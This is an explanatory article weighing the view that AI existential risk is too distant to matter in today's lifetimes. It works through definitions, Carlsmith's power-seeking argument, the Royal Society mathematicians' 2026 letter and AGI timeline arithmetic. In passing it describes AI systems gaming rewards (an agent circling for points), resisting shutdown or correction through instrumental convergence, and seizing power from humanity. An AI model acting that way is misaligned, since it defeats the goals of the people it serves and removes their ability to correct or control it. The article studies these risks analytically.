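# Scientists' doubts that AI will threaten human existence in their lifetimes

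## What it means to call AI an existential threat

As philosophers use the phrase, artificial intelligence (AI) is an existential threat if it could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Some scientists think this danger is real and near, and others think it is imaginary. A third group, which includes some very senior scientists, accepts that advanced AI may endanger humanity one day but doubts that this will happen in their lifetimes. To judge that view, readers need to know which catastrophe the scientist has in mind, what would cause it, and which step in the case for alarm the scientist rejects.

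### Extinction, loss of control and recoverable disaster

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It counts a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. An event that billions of people survived would still count if it closed off their future in this way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction alone is therefore a poor definition, because the catastrophe would be dying out early.

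Permanent loss of control is the main way AI could ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence whose first author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". People could still recover if regaining control were extremely costly, but if it were impossible, they would have lost their say over the future even if they went on living. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes such futures as ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes cases in which AI systems actively undermine human control from cases in which people passively give it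 up.

A disaster from which humanity recovers is not existential, however many people it kills. Bostrom called such risks "endurable", and his examples include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, and the survivors rebuilt, that disaster would also be endurable in his sense.

Few people in the public debate distinguish between these outcomes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found this confusion on both sides. Bengio, who is alarmed, used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Aidan Gomez, a critic of the alarm, did not distinguish between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk"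 to mean extinction, since most of the discussion concerns extinction. That would be simpler, but it would exclude permanent loss of control, which is the outcome that the most careful version of the argument for concern is meant to establish.

### Misuse, and machines with the wrong aims

Swoboda and colleagues describe two pathways by which AI might cause extinction. People might misuse AI or have accidents with it, or AI systems might pursue goals that clash with human interests.

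The main fear about misuse is weapons of mass destruction. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues showed how easily an AI system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. Biological weapons worry people more, because a pathogen spreads by itself. In 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. It is very uncertain how much AI adds to the real-world danger, because there are practical barriers to producing a weapon, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Even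 a weapon that killed millions would fall far short of causing human extinction.

The fear about AI systems' own aims starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what one wants. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the example of a racing game in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting points, assuming this would lead it to win. The agent instead learned to drive in circles, collecting points without ever winning. This is harmless in a game. But a system that planned better than people do and acted in the real world would be more likely to reach its final goal, whatever that was, if it stayed switched on, kept that goal unchanged and acquired resources. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, and it implies that a system with a badly specified goal would have reason to resist people who tried to correct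 it.

A scientist can doubt one pathway and fear the other. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Yet he told the *Mail*, in remarks that YouGov reproduces, that he worried less about a superintelligent "takeover" than about over-reliance on large interconnected systems. Hidden bugs in those systems, he said, could bring down power grids and the internet and lead to a breakdown of society. He is concerned more with accidents than with malice, but neither requires a machine with aims of its own. Conversely, a biologist who knows how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen might think that a chatbot's advice adds little, yet still fear a system that outplans the people in charge of it.

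### AGI, timelines and p(doom)

Most versions of the fear about machines' aims assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Swoboda and colleagues require good performance, similar to that of humans, over a wide range of tasks, while the Brookings commentary refers to systems that match or surpass human intelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead considers systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems must also make plans and understand with reasonable accuracy what they would gain by holding power over people. A system could meet these conditions and still fail at things a child can do, so such failures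 are weaker evidence against Carlsmith's argument than against a forecast of AGI.

A superintelligence would be more advanced still. The Brookings commentary quotes Bostrom's definition of it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It could emerge quickly through an intelligence explosion, an idea that I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines would design a still better designer, and so on, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues include this step in their reconstruction of the standard reasoning. Carlsmith relies on it less than others do, so showing that an explosion is impossible would not by itself answer his argument.

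A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. For example, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. Forecasting when AGI will arrive is different from forecasting a catastrophe, because a good deal would still have to go wrong after AGI was built.

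The other commonly quoted number is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. For example, someone might put 3% on extinction, 7% on a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, and 10% on a collapse from which the survivors recover. She could truthfully give her p(doom) as 3%, 10% or 20%, but only the first two would be estimates of existential risk, because the third includes a collapse that isn't permanent.

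An estimate of existential risk depends on its deadline as much as on the outcome it covers. Carlsmith's estimate, about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022, is for the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070 by AI systems with the wrong objectives. It excludes misuse and includes outcomes in which nobody dies, so it can't be compared directly with someone else's figure for extinction at any date. The precision of such estimates is also doubtful. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has offered one himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

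### The argument for concern, and where sceptics leave it

The standard argument about machines' aims comes down to four premises:

1. People will build very capable AI.
2. They will build it soon.
3. It may pursue aims that its makers did not intend.
4. People may fail to stop it.

Carlsmith's version of the argument has six steps: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build the systems he describes; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to deploy; (4) some of the unsafe ones will seek power in ways that do great damage (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth); (5) this will scale up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. He gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones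 hold. The probabilities therefore multiply, and two people who differ only slightly at every step can end up with very different levels of alarm. With illustrative figures (not Carlsmith's), six steps at 60% each yield about 5%, while six at 70% yield about 12%.

Sceptics reject different premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records some experts who reject the first premise, arguing that AI systems will never develop the capabilities that loss of control requires. Others reject the fourth because they expect monitoring to catch and prevent dangerous behaviour.

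The third premise draws the most philosophical criticism. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In the same way, the usefulness of power to an AI system does not show that the system would disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which is a weaker claim than that there is none. He also mentions that one could reject the argument's final step by accepting that machines will displace humanity but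 denying that this is a catastrophe, perhaps because our successors might be wiser than we are.

The second premise concerns only timing. Without it, the other three still imply that AI may one day cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says his main arguments do not require the systems to arrive within any particular period. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live long enough to see whether the claims are right. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise lists the arrival of the relevant systems "in the not-too-distant future" as a separate claim.

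People who hold the distant-risk position reject only the second premise. They think AI could threaten humanity, but not within their own lifetime or that of most adults now alive. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 comes close to this position. It called superintelligence a remote prospect and concluded that there was "still plenty of time" to solve the problem of giving such systems safe goals, but insisted that developers must eventually face that problem. However, it gave no date, and it based its case on the performance of models available that summer.

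The no-risk position holds that AI poses no existential threat at any date worth planning for. It is harder to defend than it may seem, because a critic who rules out danger from machines with their own aims must still address people misusing AI, a risk that does not depend on the third premise. People who hold the distant-risk position accept that the machines could be dangerous, so their reassurance would no longer hold if AI progressed faster than expected.

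Time also affects the other premises. If capable AI is fifty years away, researchers have that long to learn how to control it, so a person who doubts the second premise has some reason to worry less about the third and fourth. This may be why people who call the risk distant can sound as if they are dismissing the whole subject, even when they have accepted most of the argument.

### From Turing to the statement of 2023

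The fear that machines will take control dates from the early years of the electronic computer, as does the view that the danger is distant. Around 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the machines in the novel never do. In a second BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote". Yet in the same talk he thought it probable that by the end of the twentieth century a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would struggle to tell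 it from a person. Turing evidently expected a long gap between machines that could converse like people and machines that threatened them. The view that the risk is still distant today depends on a similar gap.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership. In its best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips takes resources from everything else and then fights the people who try to switch it off. That same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

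On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety announced a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

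The sentence named extinction, the narrowest of the possible outcomes. It gave no probability and did not specify whether the danger was misuse or machines with the wrong aims, so Rees could sign it alongside people who feared a takeover. It also gave no date, so a scientist who expected the danger in the twenty-second century could have signed it honestly. According to Axios, the AI researchers who alarmed the public in September 2026 did give a time frame, acknowledging a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within the next decade.

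## The Royal Society president's remark and the mathematicians' letter

The remark "not in my lifetime", which sums up the view that any threat to human existence from AI is distant, is attributed to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. A search found no interview, transcript or news report containing the words, so the date, the speaker and the question being answered are unconfirmed. Sir Paul Nurse has been president since 1 December 2025, but the undated remark could be a predecessor's. Rees, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, was president from 2005 to 2010.

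Whether or not Nurse made the remark, 42 of the Society's own mathematicians wrote to him as president on 16 September 2026 to express the opposite view, that AI had become an emergency.

### Nurse and his office

Nurse, born in January 1949, is a geneticist who shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on how cells control their division. He was also president from 2010 to 2015. He uses AI in his laboratory but does not build it, which affects how much weight his opinion of its future deserves.

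The president chairs the Council that governs the Society and represents it in public, but the Society states its positions in the reports and statements it publishes under its own name. His opinions in an interview aren't necessarily the Society's, or those of its roughly 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members, who sometimes disagree with the Society itself. In 2025 many Fellows called on it to expel Elon Musk over his part in cutting funds for American research, but it kept him, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*. "Not in my lifetime" would therefore be one scientist's judgement. The letter doesn't represent the Society's position either, since 42 signatures amount to a little over 2% of the membership.

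### What Nurse has said about AI

Nurse gave interviews to the BBC and *The Times* at the start of his term. The summary in the Royal Society's *New President speaks out on challenges to science* (2025) leads with his criticism of people who put ideology ahead of evidence, then covers research funding and the cost of visas for foreign scientists.

On 26 May 2026, Nurse appeared at the Society with Hassabis and Alison Noble, an engineer who works on medical imaging, to discuss how AI might transform science. The organisers' page, Nobel Prize's *The Future of Science With AI* (2026), also lists obstacles such as inconsistent data and the fact that many AI tools are proprietary. In the transcript, *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), Nurse talks mainly as a user of AI. Machine learning lets his laboratory analyse images in minutes instead of days. He finds language models useful for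 starting a literature survey, though the results bore him. He is much more impressed by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it lets his group test hypotheses quickly. He would like AI to be connected to every stage of an experiment and robots to do the pipetting.

He said that language models are not creative and that, although they may nudge a scientist in a new direction, a human mind should stay involved. He is excited by the prospect of people and machines producing creative ideas together.

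None of this is a forecast of danger. The doubt about creativity comes closest to a reason for thinking the danger is distant, since someone who believes these models cannot have original ideas may well expect superhuman AI to take a long time. But scientists can agree on what current systems cannot do and still expect very different timelines. Hassabis shared much of the doubt, saying that current systems cannot choose the right question, which he considers much harder than answering it, yet he still expected AGI within a few years. He had recently described the present as the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the beginning of an upheaval that would reach all of society.

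A lack of creativity would also protect people from some dangers more than others. It would offer less protection against a terrorist who wants a nerve agent, because he supplies the question and needs only a machine that is good at answering. Nurse's point is stronger when the fear is of a system outwitting the people in charge of it, because the system would have to find its own way around them, though an unoriginal plan could still work.

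The moderator that evening described Nurse as an adviser to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. It is not obvious how this link to the AI industry would influence his views, since Hassabis has a far larger stake in the company and said at the same event that keeping AGI within safe limits was a very hard problem.

Nurse does not appear in LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, a report on the King's reception for AI executives at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes Sir John Lazar on the principles launched that day, but he is president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, not the Royal Society.

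### The Society's emphasis on near-term risks

The Society was working on the risks of AI, mostly near-term ones, well before the mathematicians wrote their letter. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. In a blog post about the summit, the Royal Society (2023) cited its work on near-term challenges, including technologies that protect privacy when people share data, and the quality of information online. The week before the summit, it also held a meeting called Science x AI Safety, where delegates including Noble and the cabinet minister Michelle Donelan identified near-term risks and considered how likely each was. Their conclusions contributed to the discussions at Bletchley.

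Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had a different emphasis when he spoke at the Society shortly before the summit. According to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*, he agreed with the experts who wanted the world to treat the threat of extinction from AI like the threats of pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak was a guest and did not speak for the Society. A government report released with the speech covered more immediate risks. It warned that AI could help terrorists with propaganda, biological weapons and planning attacks, and that it would probably make cyberattacks and fraud more frequent by 2025.

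The Society's largest piece of work on the subject, *Science in the Age of AI*, followed in May 2024. Noble, who chaired the group that wrote it, said at the event with Nurse that more than 100 Fellows contributed through workshops, including some on safety and on large language models. The group's main concerns were access to computing power and data, whether other scientists can reproduce results obtained with AI, and the skills researchers will need. She added that the report barely mentions agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because they were much less common when her group was writing. She did not believe the Society was planning another report of that size, though it might look at how AI systems reason and handle uncertainty.

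An academy may put near-term harms first because it thinks extinction is remote, or because the evidence for those harms is better, since some have already happened. Its priorities alone therefore do not show that it considers extinction a distant risk. The two kinds of risk also overlap. Sunak's government counted a biological weapon made with the help of AI as a near-term risk, and such a weapon is also one of the standard scenarios for an AI catastrophe.

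### The letter of 16 September 2026

The mathematicians wanted the Society to treat the matter with much more urgency. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins with their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity and civilisation. They then write, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies."

According to Times Higher Education, the signatories argue that models made by OpenAI and Anthropic now work at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of mathematics. Because the models reached this level quickly, the signatories say, people must assume a significant chance that they will become superhuman about as quickly. They think it "highly likely" that the same systems are comparably strong in other technical fields, and they name cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical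 agents, and the targeted spread of misinformation. They say people must assume that abilities in these fields are growing just as fast, and warn that by the time the wider public can see the problem, it may be too late to act. They therefore ask the Society to use its influence to persuade government and the media that this is an emergency.

The signatories also refer to former employees of AI companies who have warned of human extinction. The best known is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by the end of the decade at 10%. The signatories write that the progress they have seen in mathematics persuades them that nobody should dismiss such statements as "hype". This is a much weaker claim than Coxon's, and someone who thought his estimate ten times too high could still sign the letter.

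Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, presented the letter to a wider public the same day in a guest post on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that people often respond to warnings about AI by saying that they have heard it all before or that the companies are merely promoting or protecting their own interests. He replies that mathematicians can see the speed of development independently and very clearly, perhaps more so than other scientists.

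This is a good answer to the charge of hype, because a specialist who gives a model a problem from her own research does not have to take the company's word for the result. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about earlier false alarms, because independent people raised some of those too. Vinge had no AI company to promote when he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023. A better reply is that the mathematicians are describing something they have already seen happen, whereas Vinge was extrapolating. But they are extrapolating too when they discuss the possibility of superhuman ability in a similarly short time.

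Tao belongs to the Society and supports the letter, but he was not eligible to sign it because he has collaborated with the AI industry. The rule kept the signatories independent, but it also excluded some of the mathematicians with the most experience of the systems in question. Readers who worry about hype will think that a reasonable trade-off, though those who mainly want to know what the models can do might have preferred to see Tao's name on the list.

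The number of signatories later rose to almost 200, according to Times Higher Education. Green had invited any mathematician to add their support, so some of the later signatories may not be members of the Society. No reply from Nurse or the Society has yet been found.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The letter appeared in the same month that OpenAI claimed to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Engineers use them all the time, but mathematicians had never established whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

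Times Higher Education wrote without qualification that an OpenAI model had "solved" the problem. The Clay institute cannot award the prize before the autumn of 2028, because its rules require a solution to be published, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Specialists may well decide sooner whether the solution is correct, but until they do, it is safest to say that OpenAI claims a solution.

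In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes a hidden mistake in the reasoning unlikely, but people must still check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

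If the Navier–Stokes proof failed, the letter would be somewhat less persuasive to the public, who can grasp a Millennium Problem more easily than a general impression of progress. Its main support would remain, because the signatories' claim is about many parts of mathematics and the models of two companies. Their claim is also fairly restrained. They say only that the models match the best people, and not in every part of the subject, whereas Stuart Russell told NDTV in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that AI systems are already better mathematicians than all the professors.

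### From mathematics to weapons

The signatories are as well qualified as anyone to judge the state of mathematics. Their claim about weapons is an inference, and most of them have no special expertise in that area. The inference is a reasonable starting point, because the companies sell general-purpose models, and the persistence and accuracy needed for a long proof should also help in finding software flaws. But some fields on their list resemble mathematics much more than others do.

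Hassabis offered a way to compare them at the event in May. He said the methods behind Google DeepMind's scientific successes suit problems with a vast number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. These criteria are only a rough guide, because he was explaining AlphaFold and drug discovery rather than language models or weapons. Mathematics meets them almost perfectly. The possible proofs are endless, and because a computer can check a formal proof, a model can train without a person checking its output.

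Cybersecurity fits nearly as well, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and the attacker can practice on a copy of the target. Of all the fields in the letter, cybersecurity is the one where people should expect an AI that is very strong in mathematics to be very strong too.

The inference holds for designing chemical agents but not for producing them. Isomorphic Labs is developing systems that predict whether a compound will be toxic, so that chemists can avoid the poisonous ones. The experiment by Urbina and colleagues showed that a person can run such a system in reverse. Somebody must still obtain the ingredients and make the substance without dying, and skill at mathematical proofs is little help with that.

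Biology is further from mathematics. Nurse complained in May that much biological data is not in a uniform format. He and Hassabis have been discussing a "virtual cell", a computer simulation of a living cell, for about thirty years. Nurse admitted that they had not got very far, though he expected this to change soon. Until it does, anyone who designs a new pathogen will have to test it in a laboratory. A 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, described in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), found that recent progress in AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens. In RAND's attack scenario, however, people rather than an autonomous AI still oversee and carry out the work.

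There is some evidence that people seek this kind of help. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for its model Claude to help with a research proposal on mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company noted that such work could also lead to better vaccines. The episode shows that at least one person asked and that a safeguard worked, but not how useful Claude's answer would have been.

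For some weapons, skill is hardly the obstacle. RAND concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. It added that this could change if governments bring AI models into the chain of decisions, or if the models gain unauthorised access. Even a brilliant mathematician cannot launch a missile without a part in that chain, and an AI would have to be given one or be good enough at hacking to take it. Autonomous weapons are similarly dangerous largely because armies choose to hand over control.

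On misinformation, AI may well be very persuasive, but the evidence for that has to come from studies of persuasion, because the ability to prove theorems has little bearing on persuasiveness.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, thinks the whole line of thought is "sci-fi". He told the Los Angeles Times that the arguments for doomsday "just don't really hold water" and that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. He works in one of the fields on the mathematicians' list and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. But he is disputing the claim that AI will end humanity, whereas the mathematicians' inference is about what AI can do. Someone could consistently expect superb AI hackers within a year or two and think that humanity will survive them.

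Unlike their claim about strength, the signatories' claim about speed is a precaution. They say people "must assume" that abilities in weapons-related fields are growing as fast as in mathematics, but they don't say they have found this. A government that has to prepare for bad outcomes might sensibly take that advice, but a scientist estimating what will probably happen in the next thirty years needs measurements in each field. Some exist, and the tests that led several companies to add safeguards in 2025 are better evidence about biology than any theorem. These tests support the mathematicians' worry, but the companies found only that they could not rule out meaningful help, which is a much weaker claim than "highly likely".

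People who think the danger is distant because they expect machines to remain poor reasoners for decades therefore have a strong reason to change their minds after reading the mathematicians' letter. Others think it is distant because a clever machine would still have to obtain laboratories and materials and get past chains of command to cause a catastrophe. They can accept everything the mathematicians say about mathematics and keep their timeline.

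## What "not in my lifetime" can mean

"Not in my lifetime" leaves open what the speaker thinks will not happen, how sure he is, and how many years he means, because nobody has established what question he was answering. On some readings, a researcher who is alarmed about AI could agree with him.

### What will not happen

The plainest meaning is that the catastrophe itself will not occur before the speaker dies. Someone could believe this for reasons that have little to do with timing. He might expect AGI next year but think that the machines will have harmless aims or that people will manage to stop them.

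He may instead mean that dangerous systems will not exist in his lifetime. This is the distant-risk position, and it depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Stuart Russell, who is among the most alarmed of the senior researchers, agrees with part of it. He stressed in AFP's *Doomsday tech* that existential fears do not concern current systems, and that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk for the next year or two. He and the speaker would disagree about how soon dangerous systems could arrive.

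The speaker may instead mean that the danger does not deserve action now. This is a practical judgement that neither of the other claims implies. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable. Even so, he wants governments to regulate AI.

Any of these claims may also rest on an unstated condition. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, and added, "It depends on what we do next." Similarly, a scientist who doubts the threat may be confident because he expects governments and companies to take precautions. If a minister hears him and drops those precautions, the scientist no longer has that reason for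 confidence.

### How sure the speaker is

People who say "not in my lifetime" often mean that something probably won't happen, although the phrase sounds like a flat denial. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. A 77-year-old scientist who shared that estimate could truthfully say that he did not expect AI to kill everyone in his lifetime, since he would think survival nine times as likely. The public would find his statement reassuring and Hinton's alarming, even though the two men agreed.

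A low probability is reassuring only if it is low enough for the stakes. Nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, although it would probably land safely. A flat denial would settle the matter, but it needs far better evidence than a claim of low probability. The speaker would have to know of an obstacle that nobody can overcome within their lifetime, not just be unable to see how anyone would overcome it.

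### Whose lifetime

Nurse is 77. The Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom*, based on deaths in 2021–2023, give a man of that age another 10.1 years on average and a woman 11.7. At 20, the figures are 59.4 and 63.2. American figures are similar at 77 but a little lower for young people. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives a man of 20 another 56.7 years and a woman 61.7.

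These tables apply recent death rates to the rest of a person's life. The Office for National Statistics' *National life tables* (2025) notes that they do not truly estimate how long someone will live, because death rates change. The Office's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) allows for projected improvements in death rates. This adds nearly five years for people aged 26 in 2026, giving men another 59.2 years instead of 54.3 and women 62.6 instead of 58.0. Ten years is therefore a fair round figure for the speaker, and sixty is somewhat low for a listener of 20.

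On those figures, the speaker's lifetime runs to about 2036 and the listener's to about 2086. If she takes his words as reassurance about her own life, she extends his forecast by fifty years. Even his deadline is vague, because about half of British men aged 77 live to 87 and about one in ten live to 95.

### A worked example

The difference in age can change the risk several times over. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel when AGI would arrive (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, so the panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then.

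We can extend this estimate to other dates by assuming that AGI has the same chance, *h*, of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of no AGI in the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 is then (1 − *h*)²⁴. Setting this equal to 60% gives *h* ≈ 2.1%. The chance of AGI within 10 years is therefore 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%, and within 60 years it is 1 − 0.979⁶⁰, or about 72%.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe once it exists. Multiplying gives the speaker about a 1% chance of seeing the catastrophe and the listener about 3.6%.

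The constant yearly chance fits the panel's other answers fairly well. It gives 24% by 2039, 56% by 2065 and about 79% by 2100, compared with 20%, 60% and 80% from the panel's figures. It puts slightly too much of the risk in the near future, so about 15% may be closer to the panel's view of the risk over the speaker's ten years.

Other assumptions matter more:

- **The catastrophe follows AGI at once.** If it took ten years, the speaker's risk would fall almost to zero, while the listener's would fall only to 3.3%.
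- **The 5% is the same whenever AGI arrives.** If an early arrival left less time to prepare, the risk would be higher for AGI that came in the speaker's lifetime.
- **Only AGI is dangerous.** The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A secret military system would not count, and neither would one that cost six times as much as a person. Both could be dangerous, as could a weaker system in the hands of a terrorist.
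- **The medians can stand for the panel.** Multiplying one median by another gives a number that no particular expert need believe. In an earlier report on the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also record that the institute corrected its reporting of an earlier question that relied on panellists' later judgement.

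A faster forecast changes the speaker's risk much more than the listener's. The panel's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so using their forecast makes little difference. But Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warn of imminent superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI within a few years, as Demis Hassabis does, might give it even odds of arriving by 2031. In the table, the 5% stays the same and only the forecast changes.

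| Forecast of AGI | Yearly chance | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 60 years | Catastrophe within 10 years | Catastrophe within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts (40% by 2050) | 2.1% | 19% | 72% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Panel's superforecasters (40% by 2047) | 2.4% | 22% | 77% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Even odds by 2031 (illustrative) | 12.9% | 75% | nearly 100% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The speaker's age protects him only if the forecast is slow. On the experts' forecast, the listener's risk is almost four times the speaker's. On the fastest forecast, it is only a third higher, because most of the danger then falls within the speaker's lifetime too. The 5% assumption matters as much as the date, and anyone who thinks 20% is more realistic can multiply the last two columns by four.

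All the forecasts in such a table must be for the same milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines from forecasters whose original model predicted when the "Automated Coder" would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI could exist years before a system that beat strong professionals at every desk job, so its date doesn't belong in the table.

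### From "distant" to "no need to act now"

Many people who hear that a danger is distant conclude that nobody needs to work on it yet. Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument. In an early 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the technology he was working on to the AI that people feared. He went on to say, as quoted in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, settlers there might be dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

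Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. He admitted there that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version in which he adds that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

Ng was guessing when he told Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years, a range that leaves out every date his listeners might live to see. Waiting would have been sensible if he had known that AGI was centuries away. But if he meant a 50% chance within 200 years, and the chance was the same each year, a 20-year-old listener would still have about a 19% chance of seeing AGI. Ng could fairly object that AGI is very unlikely in the early years because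 several discoveries have to come first, but he would then need some way to tell how many remained.

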